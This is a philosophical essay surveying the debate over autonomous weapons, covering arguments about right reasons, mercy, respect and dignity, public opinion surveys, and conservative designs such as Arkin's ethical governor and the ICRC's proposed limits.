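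Artillery crews also fire for general reasons at people they cannot see, and their shells take time to land. If a commander's reasons are good enough for artillery, they should often be good enough for an autonomous weapon, at least when it works quickly and in a small area. The longer the weapon searches, the less its commander's reasons apply to the people it finds.

If a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons, then a weapon with a hateful commander can kill for the wrong reasons after all, by proxy. Young considers this possibility but denies that it favours regular troops, or even ideal ones, over autonomous weapons. A hateful commander can give orders to soldiers too, though the soldiers might refuse.

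### Whether motives affect permissibility

The discussion so far has assumed that the motives behind a killing can make it wrong. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, contrasts two traditions. In the agent-centred tradition, which derives from Thomas Aquinas, whether a killing is permissible depends partly on the killer's intentions. In the target-centred tradition, it depends on whether the target is liable to attack. If the target-centred tradition is right, a weapon that has no reasons for acting can permissibly kill someone who is liable.

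Michael Slote's strongly agent-centred theory implies that an act is right only if it comes from a virtuous motive. Purves and colleagues defend the view that a right intention is necessary but not sufficient for acting rightly, though they do not need a claim as general as Slote's.

But suppose that a gunman is firing on a medical convoy and the only person who can stop him is the racist soldier, who would love to shoot him. It would be absurd to tell the soldier to hold fire until he has a better motive. He may shoot, and probably must. His hatred makes him a worse person and may make us reluctant to praise him, but the people in the convoy are still entitled to his help. Likewise, the spiteful man in the flower example is allowed to give Mary flowers.

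Purves and colleagues say their objection can be put in Julia Markovits's terms. On her account, an action has *moral worth* if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. The objection is then that an autonomous weapon cannot perform actions with moral worth. That is presumably true of present weapons, but plenty of permissible actions lack moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only to keep her customers does nothing wrong. Purves and colleagues have to show that killing, unlike giving change, is wrong unless it has moral worth, and the gunman case suggests otherwise.

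A weaker version of their claim seems right. Even if the racist soldier may shoot the gunman, his commander has some reason to send somebody else if he can. Most patients would rather have a nurse who cares about them than an equally skilled one who does not, and perhaps commanders should likewise prefer soldiers who understand what they are doing when they kill. But this is only a reason for choosing between equally capable options, since it would be strange to choose the caring nurse if she made twice as many mistakes with the drugs.

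In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, Burri (2018) argues against the idea that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon made it. She examines four arguments for the idea and finds none convincing.

Madock tries to refute the right-reasons argument with an imaginary war. Nations agree to fight only with autonomous weapons, in a zone without civilians, and to accept the result, much as duellists do. Nobody suffers or dies, so this war must be permissible. Yet the weapons cannot act for the right reasons, so the argument seems to imply that the war is impermissible. Madock concludes that the argument is mistaken. But Purves and colleagues object to machines that decide whether people live or die, and the machines in this war only destroy one another. They also do not say that the use of autonomous weapons is always impermissible, so they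 can accept that this war is permissible without contradicting themselves.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car doesn't act for reasons either, and in an emergency it might decide who dies. Purves and colleagues give two arguments for treating cars differently from weapons. Cars are meant to transport people safely, so lethal choices are not part of their normal operation. Such choices are also rare for a car, whereas an autonomous weapon would make them routinely.

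Dombrovszki thinks this is still a double standard. He replies to the point about frequency that soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, and by that measure cars and weapons are not very far apart. But Purves and colleagues object to a machine killing even a legitimate target, so his reply assumes what they deny. He makes a stronger point when he asks how many lethal decisions a machine may make. There may eventually be hundreds of millions of driverless cars, so rare choices could add up to a large number. And if it is wrong in one respect for a machine to choose who dies, it is hard to see why it would matter how often it does so.

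Dombrovszki says that in a just war autonomous weapons would also serve to protect the innocent and bring peace sooner. That is a fair description of their ultimate purpose, but they achieve it by killing people, whereas a car still does its job if a pedestrian jumps out of its way. This difference is important, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons are probably responding to it. But it is a difference in what the designers and users intend. The car and the weapon are equally incapable of acting for reasons, so the difference does not show that this incapacity matters more in the weapon.

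Purves and colleagues accept that if their distinction fails, any artificial intelligence that makes morally serious decisions should have to meet a high standard, which perhaps no autonomous system could meet. This is consistent, but if driverless cars turned out to prevent many deaths, holding them to that standard could mean losing many lives. Purves and colleagues could avoid most of this loss by saying that the lives saved outweigh the objection.

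### How much the reason weighs

They could say this because, as in their first argument, they regard the reason against autonomous weapons as only pro tanto.

Suppose engineers give a landmine sensors, so that it explodes under soldiers but not under farmers. Purves and colleagues accept that this mine faces a serious objection that an ordinary mine does not, since only the new mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They also accept that it would be morally better in one respect, because it would spare civilians. If armies had to use one or the other, hardly anybody would hesitate to choose the new mine, or feel that something valuable had been lost. That is some evidence that the objection is weaker than Purves and colleagues suppose.

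The safety of an army's own soldiers also matters. In 2010, before the joint paper, Strawser defended a *principle of unnecessary risk*. Roughly, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should not expose that person to lethal risk if a safer means would do as well, other things being equal. He used it to argue for remotely piloted drones, and it seems to support autonomous weapons too. But *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that Strawser thought the principled objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the principle. It also asks whether an attack can get any safer than "bombing the enemy from a bunker in Nevada".

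For a drone pilot in Nevada, the answer is probably no, so autonomy would add little to that side of the balance. For soldiers who have to clear a trench, or who cannot use remote control because the enemy is jamming their signals, it could add a lot.

### Declining to kill

Leveringhaus has a different explanation of what is lost when a machine replaces a soldier. A soldier can refuse to fire even at a legitimate target, and many soldiers have not engaged the enemy despite their orders. An autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a target. If no human is present at that point, nobody can revise the decision to kill.

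Suppose the sergeant comes across an enemy crew who have not surrendered but are plainly lost and exhausted, and who pose little danger for now. On the traditional view they are liable to attack, but she lets them go out of pity. Leveringhaus thinks this can be the better choice even though she has no duty to make it, because morality involves more than rights. His point concerns whether some people survive who would otherwise have died. It does not depend on the motives of soldiers who do kill, so it avoids the main difficulty for Purves and colleagues.

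He admits that modern weapons had already made this kind of mercy difficult. The NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets in the Kosovo war flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. But each pilot still had to decide whether to release the bomb, and an autonomous weapon removes that decision. He also concedes that a large enough reduction in casualties could justify the loss of this mercy, since soldiers have no obligation to show it to combatants.

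Leveringhaus concludes that defenders of autonomous weapons must show that the weapons' benefits are high. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) instead puts the burden on people who want a ban, because they are asking governments to give up a technology that could transform war. The two positions are compatible, because an army may need a strong justification before it uses a weapon, while campaigners need one before they ask every state to outlaw it.

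A weapon could be programmed to spare some legitimate targets, such as crews moving away from the fighting, but it would spare only the kinds of people its designers had thought of. A soldier has the discretion to show mercy in situations nobody anticipated. She can also use that discretion to shoot a prisoner against orders, so how much an army loses by giving it up depends partly on how its soldiers have tended to use it.

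## Respect for the people targeted

On the traditional view, a soldier may kill a lost and exhausted enemy crew, so she does them a favour if she lets them go. Suppose instead that the farmland munition finds a crew who are fit, armed and on their way to attack a village. None of them wants to surrender, and any gunner on the ground would fire at them too. The munition would kill them no sooner and no more painfully than the gunner would. Yet many people feel that these men would have a complaint against whoever sent the munition, beyond any complaint about dying in a war. Several philosophers have tried to work out what that complaint could be.

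### Nagel and Sparrow

Arguments that autonomous weapons disrespect the people they target usually begin with Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972). Nagel held that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject" and must express an attitude to him rather than just to the situation. Killing can meet this condition, since someone who shoots at a machine-gunner is responding to what the man himself is doing, and the man could see that. An army that starves a town to weaken its garrison violates the condition, because it attacks its enemies by harming people who have done nothing to it. Nagel also condemned weapons so cruel that they "attack the men, not the soldier".

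Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. In 2016 he used Nagel's idea to make another argument against them. In his view, a soldier who applies the rule of distinction acknowledges what makes the person in front of her a combatant rather than someone with a right to be left alone. When a weapon picks the target, nobody acknowledges this. Sparrow wrote that, in a fundamental sense, "there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies.

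Sparrow saw the difficulty himself. If the weapon is not an agent, one can describe it as a tool with which the officer who launched it tries to kill, so there is a relation between the officer and the people the weapon finds. The officer does not know who they will be, but this is also true of an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away.

Sparrow therefore added a second argument, that the relation is disrespectful even if it exists. What counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no pain, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but a soldier who does what everyone around him regards as mutilation shows contempt for the dead man. Sparrow thought most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as a similar insult.

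### Cruise missiles and evil weapons

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Artillery crews and missile officers do not acknowledge anything about the particular people they kill. If their weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why autonomous weapons would not be. Jenkins and Purves also argued that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but would kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, then sending the weapons is consistent with respect as we ordinarily understand it.

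Sparrow answered in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) by defending the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He first rejected the usual defences of this idea. One is that nobody could use certain weapons discriminately, but an army can lay landmines behind a marked fence where no civilian goes. If evil weapons were wrong only because their use failed the tests of distinction or proportionality, they would not need a separate category. Extreme suffering does not distinguish them either, because accepted weapons also cause a great deal of it.

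According to Skerker and colleagues, his own explanation is that autonomous weapons fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets and add to the horror of war. But in a note he conceded that only the most hard-line moralist would refuse to use an evil weapon no matter how many lives were at stake. He suggested saying instead that its use is a moral tragedy even when it saves lives.

Jenkins and Purves were not persuaded. In their later paper with Michael Skerker, they point out that poison gas and napalm are cruel to the people they hit, whereas an autonomous weapon need not be. They also suspect that Sparrow misread Nagel, who cared mainly about why someone is targeted. On this reading, it is disrespectful to attack a man because of his ethnic group or because he happens to be in a certain place, but not because he took up arms. A sophisticated weapon could meet Nagel's condition by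 attacking only people who had taken up arms.

They are probably right about Nagel, although in 1972 he could take it for granted that a human being would do the aiming. Sparrow's appeal to convention holds up better, because it requires only that people understand a munition as an insult and a missile as not one, whether or not there is any deeper difference between them. But the reason it gives against using autonomous weapons is not very strong. If bodies were lying across the only road to a hospital and engineers could clear them in time only with a bulldozer, nobody would make the ambulances wait, even though this would normally be a shocking way to treat the dead. A convention of this kind would probably also give way to a weapon that spared many lives.

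### Ceding the right not to be killed

Skerker and colleagues think that Sparrow was right about the disrespect but did not find its source. They look for it in the rights that soldiers have against one another. A *claim-right* is a right that puts other people under a duty, as my right not to be hit puts you under a duty not to hit me. A *liberty-right* is a permission, which a person has when she is under no duty to refrain. If I cede a claim-right to you, you gain a liberty-right. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

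1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and this involves ceding some claim-rights to the people who work for them.
2. Combatants therefore cede the right not to be directly targeted to enemy combatants who follow the norms of war.
3. Ceding a right gives the recipient a permission, and only a being that can bear duties can hold a permission.
4. An autonomous weapon cannot bear duties.
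5. So combatants have not ceded this right to autonomous weapons.
6. A commander's permission to kill does not allow her to hand the killing over to something that could not have received the permission itself.
7. So a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to kill enemy combatants violates their rights.

The first two steps are easier to see in policing. Officers could not protect anyone if every suspect kept a full right not to be stopped and arrested, so people who benefit from policing, including tourists in a foreign country, cede part of that right to officers who follow the rules. Soldiers likewise could not defend their state if enemy soldiers kept a full right not to be attacked, and each side benefits from a system in which both can fight within limits. Skerker and colleagues say that we can model soldiers as agreeing to this when they enlist, though they do not claim that soldiers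 expressly agree. A soldier does not give up his right to life outright, since anyone could then kill him, including a civilian with a grudge.

The third step assumes that a permission involves a choice. Someone who is permitted to fire is also permitted not to, and must be able to consider which to do. The fourth step follows from the paper's conditions for bearing duties. The main one is that the bearer has something at stake in its own life and can therefore understand what other people's lives mean to them.

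If the argument works, it explains the complaint of the crew in the field. A wounded volunteer cannot reasonably resent the enemy rifleman who shot him, because he gave men like that rifleman permission to try. He never gave a machine permission, so he can reasonably resent the officer who sent one. Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow was trying to express this when he called autonomous weapons systems (AWS) disrespectful. On their view, "all AWS targets are illegitimate targets", including people whom a soldier could lawfully attack.

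The argument also avoids a weakness of the argument from right reasons, which depends on how many human soldiers kill for good reasons. The present argument requires only that soldiers have the *capacity* to respond to moral reasons, whether or not they use it. But this makes it an odd account of respect. Heller quotes a drone pilot who described remote combat as "like a video game". Unless he is a sociopath, he has the capacity, so on this account the people he kills have no special complaint, while an officer who agonises all night before launching an autonomous weapon wrongs everyone it kills. It is not obvious that the officer shows less respect than the pilot.

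The starting point is also open to dispute. On the revisionist view, an aggressor's soldier has usually lost his right not to be attacked, rather than ceding it to anyone in particular, so it is less clear why it should matter what attacks him. Skerker and colleagues also set aside conscripts, who did not choose to enlist and make up much of many armies. They reply that they want to explain why people find these weapons grotesque, not to convert sceptics. They suspect that the feeling comes from the way soldiers, and perhaps the public, understand soldiering. One of the three admits to not feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

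### The accountant and the negotiator's daughter

The argument depends mostly on step 6, which Skerker and colleagues support with two examples. A client lets her accountant see her financial documents, but the accountant may not send them to another firm for assessment. An executive negotiating a deal may not hand his authority to his seven-year-old daughter.

The first example shows that some permissions are personal. The people at the other firm can bear duties, so sending them the documents must be wrong for some other reason. A closer comparison would be an accountant who runs the documents through tax software on her own computer. The software cannot bear duties, and it may even select which receipts to flag, but the client has no complaint as long as the accountant chose the software carefully and takes responsibility for the return.

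The daughter is a better example because she cannot hold the authority, but she would also be very bad at the job. Suppose the executive instead used a program that bought steel from whichever supplier offered the best price, within limits he had set. The suppliers would be dealing with his company, and they would not usually feel slighted that no person had picked them. Killing is much more serious than buying steel. That is a good reason to demand more care, but it does not show that using a program to select among targets means giving away one's permission.

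Skerker and colleagues say that armies of trained dogs, children or sadistic killers would also wrong the soldiers they attacked. Sending children into battle mostly wrongs the children. Dogs are a more interesting case, because a guard dog can choose whom to attack and bears no duties. A commando mauled by a dog after breaking into an airbase at night may well have preferred a bullet, but that is because of the way dogs injure people. It would be surprising if he also had a valid complaint that the base had violated a right he had ceded only to humans.

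### A mere weapon or a full agent

A journal referee put a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. If an autonomous weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is just a weapon, and the person who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be able to appreciate the value of life, which makes it a moral agent to which soldiers can cede their rights after all. Either way, the referee argued, no one has handed killing over to something that cannot hold permission to kill.

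They accept the first half, which is a large concession because their argument then does not apply to the farmland munition or, probably, to any weapon now in service. The crew on their way to the village have no complaint of this kind.

One reply is that a weapon could be sophisticated enough to do the targeting itself without being a moral agent, because a machine can avoid many mistakes of fact and timing without any moral judgement.

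They are right that reliability does not require moral agency, but their reply does not explain why making a weapon more reliable should mean that its commander is no longer the one who kills. Suppose engineers keep improving the farmland munition, so that it first learns to recognise white flags, then wounded men, then ambulances. On this account, it starts as a mere weapon and wrongs no lawful target, but at some point it becomes good enough to do the targeting itself, and from then on it violates the rights of every soldier it kills. An army that wanted to respect its enemies would have to stop improving the weapon just before that point, even though each improvement had made it less likely to kill someone who was surrendering.

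Skerker and colleagues could say that it matters whether the choice of target is the machine's own, not how accurate the machine is. But then they need to explain what makes a choice the machine's own when the machine is not a moral agent, and they do not do so.

Their model of how soldiers cede rights also suggests how a commander could permissibly use autonomous weapons. In the model, we imagine norms that let each army pursue its aims while sparing its enemies needless suffering. If a weapon recognised surrender more reliably than frightened infantrymen do, soldiers on both sides would have reason to accept a norm that let commanders use it. Under that norm the commander would hold the permission to kill, as she does when she fires a missile, so although the argument shows that a machine cannot hold such a permission, it does not show that the machine needs one.

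### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur, made a simpler argument that does not depend on a theory of soldiers' rights. He thought the decision to use deadly force is so grave that a human should make it afresh each time. A machine "without morality or mortality", he argued, cannot do justice to the decision, even if it is more accurate than a person. Letting it decide means treating someone as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer similarly write that the victim becomes a data point.

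Peter Asaro gave the idea a legal form in 2012, arguing that we cannot automate morally rich laws because lawmakers design them for people to interpret. Due process, for example, includes the right to question whether a rule fits one's case and to appeal to another person's understanding. His argument is persuasive for courts and probably for policing. It applies less well to war, where the law lets a pilot bomb a barracks without hearing from anyone inside. A soldier who raises his hands to surrender is an important exception, because he is appealing to another person's understanding.

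The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* derives a similar conclusion from Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. If treating people that way is wrong, it seems equally wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. But a lottery is also a mere means, and a doctor with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients may reasonably draw lots. Neither patient could say that she had treated him as a thing. So whether it is disrespectful to let a mechanism decide presumably depends on why people do so and whether they thought about those it would affect.

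Heller divides arguments from dignity into those about the attacker's failure to recognise the victim's humanity and those about what the victim experiences. He replies to the first kind, as Jenkins and Purves do, that most modern killing is just as impersonal. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet don't know the names of the people below. The Brimstone missile finds a tank by its radar signature. Most American drone killings have been "signature strikes" on groups of men who fitted a pattern of behaviour but whose names nobody knew. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, attacks any submarine within its range.

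These comparisons are a problem for anyone who objects only to autonomous weapons, but they do not show that autonomous weapons are unobjectionable. Signature strikes set a poor standard of respect for human dignity, and someone can consistently find both disturbing for the reasons Heyns gives.

The second kind of argument is weaker. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer more psychologically when they expect to be killed by machines. Heller points out that the evidence concerns drones with human pilots, and that someone on the ground cannot tell whether a person or a program fired the missile. He adds that some people might prefer to face a machine. It does not choose its victims out of racial hatred, and, as the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh notes, it spares a dying man the anguish of pleading with someone who could take pity on him and won't. These preferences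 surely vary, since a man who thinks he might persuade his attacker to spare him would rather face a human.

### Heller against Schwarz and Renic

Heller's most general complaint is that arguments of this kind would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians and caused soldiers less unnecessary suffering. He thinks nobody can refute such a position; one either accepts its premises or rejects them.

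The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic answered him in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They deny that critics idealise human soldiers. They call humans "an endless disappointment in war", but argue that it still matters that a machine does not understand what a life is worth or how horrible a violent death is. They say Heller's torpedo is a poor comparison, because the weapons that worry critics will choose among far more kinds of target with far more freedom. They also distinguish knowing a target's characteristics from understanding what a human target is. A soldier who fires into a wood to find out whether anyone is there understands what it would mean to hit someone, even though he does not know whom he may hit.

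That distinction is the best part of their case, and it picks out something the missile officer has and the missile lacks. But the officer who launches an autonomous weapon has it too. For their argument to apply to her, Schwarz and Renic have to show that her understanding does not extend to what the weapon later does. They ask whether programming a system in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. It is different, but it need not be worse. They describe operators of Project Maven, a US targeting system, who approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An officer who spends a day deciding whether to send a munition into a field may show more respect for the people in it than an operator who clicks "accept" on each of them.

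In his 2025 rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller calls his argument "unabashedly consequentialist". He judges autonomous weapons against human soldiers rather than a fixed level of reliability. An army may use one in a given situation only if the state shows that it would comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but thinks they may take decades to meet it in close fighting in cities, or may never do so. He says he will gladly join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they cannot make war less deadly for civilians.

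He also argues that the law of war has a "machine logic". It classifies people as combatants or civilians, or as fighting or surrendering, mostly by what others can see. A soldier who privately wants to give up is still a lawful target until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. This usefully corrects the idea that soldiers have to read minds before they fire. But the man on the farmland vehicle has raised an arm and is holding something pale. Someone still has to interpret what he is doing, because his visible actions don't settle whether he is surrendering.

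Heller then asks why letting machines with no conception of life's value kill people would make war more violent, and complains that Schwarz and Renic don't state the logic of their argument. This partly misses the point, because a claim about dignity need not be a prediction about violence. If hospital staff photograph unconscious patients for fun, they wrong those patients, even if no patient ever finds out and the hospital's survival rate is excellent. Heyns can say that an army wrongs the people it lets a machine select as targets, even if it kills no more of them than it otherwise would.

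But the hospital example also shows why Heller's question is hard to avoid. Hardly anyone would choose a hospital with twice the death rate just to be safe from the photographs. A soldier who might be wounded or want to surrender has a similar interest in facing whichever weapon is more likely to detect this. Schwarz and Renic do not say how much of that safety is worth giving up for the dignity of being chosen as a target by a human. They do doubt that the machines will be safer, pointing out, for instance, that Heller's accuracy figure of 94.78% is for classifying consumer products and comes from the company that sells the software. This is a fair objection to the present evidence, but not to killing by machine as such.

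### What the public thinks

Sparrow's argument from convention depends on what people believe. He cited a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 39% of respondents strongly opposed weapons that choose and fire at targets by themselves and another 16% somewhat opposed them. Carpenter did not ask respondents for their reasons. In a 2021 survey that Human Rights Watch published, 61% were opposed, and about two thirds of those said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line. So roughly 40% of all respondents in that survey had this moral objection.

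A larger study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), separates the moral objection from other attitudes. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, the AI either advised a human, acted with a human in the loop or acted on its own. The researchers also measured "principled opposition", the view that it is morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions without human control. They registered their predictions before collecting the data.

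Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Principled opposition mattered mainly for this use and did not explain much about attitudes to military AI in general. The best predictor of support across the six uses was the belief that AI is beneficial, followed by a hawkish outlook on foreign policy. Contrary to one prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI were *more* supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a strategic necessity.

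These results give Sparrow some support if respect depends partly on shared understandings. People in both China and Taiwan rank fully autonomous killing last, and an act conveys disrespect most clearly when both sides see it as disrespectful. The results also suggest that people who dislike the idea of a machine that kills on its own are objecting fairly specifically to its autonomy, rather than to military technology in general.

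However, an option can come last without most people rejecting it, and people can believe that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without believing that machines wrong the soldiers they kill. They might fear for civilians, or want somebody to blame when things go wrong. Besides, a belief isn't shown to be true by the number of respondents who hold it. Most people once thought many harmless things disrespectful, and we do not conclude that they were right, though there may still have been some reason not to offend them.

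Surveys could be more useful for testing Skerker and colleagues' explanation. They predict that people who accept the moral equality of combatants will feel the aversion whether or not the doctrine is true. Accepting the doctrine is different from being hawkish or not, since someone can be eager to use force and still think that enemy soldiers have no right to fight back. A researcher could ask people whether a soldier on the unjust side does wrong by fighting, and then whether it would be worse for him to be killed by a machine than by a rifle. If the answers were unrelated, the aversion would probably have another source.

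## Conservative engagement rules

Someone who doubts that machines can make moral judgements might still let one do a job that requires very few. Hardly anyone worries about whether a ship's missile defences can make moral judgements, because an object that flies at a warship with the speed and heading of a missile is almost certainly a missile. One proposal extends this reasoning to other autonomous weapons, allowing an army to use a weapon with limited moral capacities if people have narrowed its task until it requires little moral judgement, and if it holds fire when in doubt. A conservative engagement rule makes holding fire the default and permits attack only in narrow conditions that people set beforehand.

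A conservative rule changes the problem of the man on the hull with the pale cloth, because the programmer no longer has to list every sign of surrender, which would be impossible. She lists the conditions for attack instead, and the munition keeps circling over anything that does not meet them, including scenes she never imagined. The proposal will still not satisfy people who think that a machine must never select a human target.

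### Waiting to be shot at

Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at night without slowing down. The soldier on duty has a few seconds to judge whether the driver is a suicide bomber or just hasn't seen the sign. If she waits and the driver is a bomber, she dies, so most of us would let her fire on weaker evidence than usual. A robot at the same checkpoint has no life to protect. Don Howard argues in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* that it can therefore err on the side of not firing, where a human might rightly err on the side of self-defence.

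Waiting also provides evidence of who is a fighter. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that where fighters wear no uniforms, soldiers often have to treat people as civilians until they do something violent. That may well be shooting at the soldiers. If a fighter shoots at a machine instead, the army loses some equipment and learns who the fighter is.

A machine can be more cautious about firing because it has no life to lose, but this advantage shrinks when it is guarding people. A robot escorting an aid convoy cannot wait for the first rocket, because it might hit a lorry full of nurses. An army may also decline to use the advantage, because robots are expensive and a commander with only four may want them to shoot first. A robot is cautious only if someone programs it to be, and Howard concedes that other militaries could make "fire" the default.

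### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for a weapon of this kind is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which he and two colleagues prototyped and tested in simulation in about 2009. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe bounds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

The robot operates only on a mission for which someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility. Arkin compares the robot to a soldier, who may use lethal force only in support of a mission, and concludes that "at the highest level, a human is still in the loop". Within the mission, each proposed attack must pass four checks.

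1. *Identification.* The robot's perception software classifies a possible target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot does not attack, though it may move to get a better view.
2. *Prohibitions.* The governor compares the situation with a list of forbidden attacks. Prohibitions from the laws of war sit in long-term memory, and changing them takes special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for the mission, such as a ban on attacks outside certain boundaries. A single match blocks the attack.
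3. *Obligations.* The governor then searches for a rule that requires an attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, the robot holds fire, even if the attack would be lawful.
4. *Collateral harm.* The governor works through the available weapons and the points from which the robot could release them, estimates the harm to civilians and buildings, and checks it against a table. The table gives the most harm that is acceptable for a target of each level of importance, from 1 to 5.

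If an attack fails a check, the governor blocks it and reports the rule responsible. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor sends friendly forces a request to take the target prisoner.

The third check makes the design unusually conservative, because the robot may not fire merely because nothing prohibits it. The design draws on deontic logic, the logic of prohibitions, obligations and permissions. Arkin described this to Robohub as a more transparent kind of framework. An engineer can read the rules and see why the robot did not fire.

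A human operator can override the governor. According to Howard, the robot would first remind the operator that the attack might be a war crime. An override makes sense if the governor has misclassified a barracks as a school, but it also means that how conservative the weapon is depends on the operator.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. Its controller proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. Howard compares this to the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and says a drone with Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital on its own. That is plausible if the hospital's coordinates were in its memory, or if it could see a red cross on the roof.

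In the other, more troubling simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi stopped nearby. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and chose one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi. The convoy's importance was only 2 out of 5, but the table allowed a low level of civilian harm for such a target.

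The software also began with the most effective weapon and would have tried a weaker one only if it had found no acceptable release point. The drone carried four smaller missiles, which the prototype treated as dangerous to civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. Each missile had a 20% chance of success against the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one of the four would succeed was 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. An officer might well have accepted the lower chance to spare the taxi. All these figures were hypothetical. A programmer could easily change the search order, but with any order she would be deciding how much military success to give up to save a taxi driver's life.

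Arkin and his colleagues also assumed that accurate identification would eventually be possible. If the perception software wrongly classifies a farmer as a combatant with 99% confidence, the later rules will prevent an attack on him only if he is near a hospital.

### A machine that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin asks too much of a machine, because software that works out everything ethically permissible, including what is proportionate, may introduce fatal errors of its own, particularly when interests conflict. They propose a minimal design called MinAI. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon's only moral task is to abort the strike if it detects something protected that they did not expect, such as a red cross, a protected site or a signal of surrender. Galliott and Scholz consider developing such weapons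 a moral duty, but they think building something like Arkin's governor goes beyond duty and might even turn out to be wrong.

Software that can only veto an attack, as in the minimal design, can be justified at a much lower level of reliability than software that gives permission to fire, as long as commanders don't become careless because they trust the veto. If the veto software misses a red cross, the bomb hits the hospital, but an ordinary bomb would have hit it too. A mistake by software that gives permission can kill somebody whom no person had chosen to attack.

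However, by the standard definition, a weapon that strikes only targets people have chosen is not autonomous. Galliott and Scholz make a good case for putting vetoes into guided missiles, but this does not show that a machine may select its own targets. An army probably should add their veto to the farmland munition. The munition would then spare vehicles with a red cross and crews with raised hands, but its default would still be to attack anything else that matched its profile.

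### Limits on target, area and time

An army can also be conservative without clever software, by limiting where and when it uses a weapon. The ICRC proposed rules of this kind in 2021, and its *Autonomous weapons* summarises them. They included the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature, both of which the ICRC repeated in 2026. They would also confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians and limit the duration, area and scale of their use. A human would supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

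The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the clearest reasoning for these limits. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what it will strike, or exactly when or where. She therefore has to judge in advance whether *every* strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This may be possible for a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for an hour, because few things could happen, but nobody can do it for a weapon that roams a province for a week.

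The limit on target types works in the same way. A tank is a military objective whenever the weapon finds it, but a civilian lorry carrying enemy troops is a military objective only while it is used that way, and an hour later it might be full of refugees. The limit on scale matters because a commander can foresee the effects of a single munition much better than those of a swarm.

Armies already follow most of these limits, according to the ICRC. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises nearly all of them. But the ICRC sees armies starting to loosen these limits, and no treaty stops them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations at the UN in November.

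### What caution does to the numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can achieve. Suppose an autonomous weapon searches an area with 1,000 people, of whom 50 are combatants. On its loose setting, it engages 90% of combatants and mistakenly engages 1% of civilians. Its strict setting requires more certainty before engaging, so it engages only 60% of combatants and 0.05% of civilians.

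| Setting | People in the area | Combatants engaged | Civilians engaged | Share of engagements that hit civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50 combatants, 950 civilians | 45 | 9.5 | about 17% |
| Strict | 50 combatants, 950 civilians | 30 | 0.475 | about 1.6% |
| Loose | 50 combatants, 50 civilians | 45 | 0.5 | about 1.1% |

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but on the loose setting more than one engagement in six hits a civilian, because there are nineteen civilians for every combatant. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate, *M* the number of combatants and *C* the number of civilians, then

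share of engagements that hit civilians = *fC* / (*fC* + *dM*)

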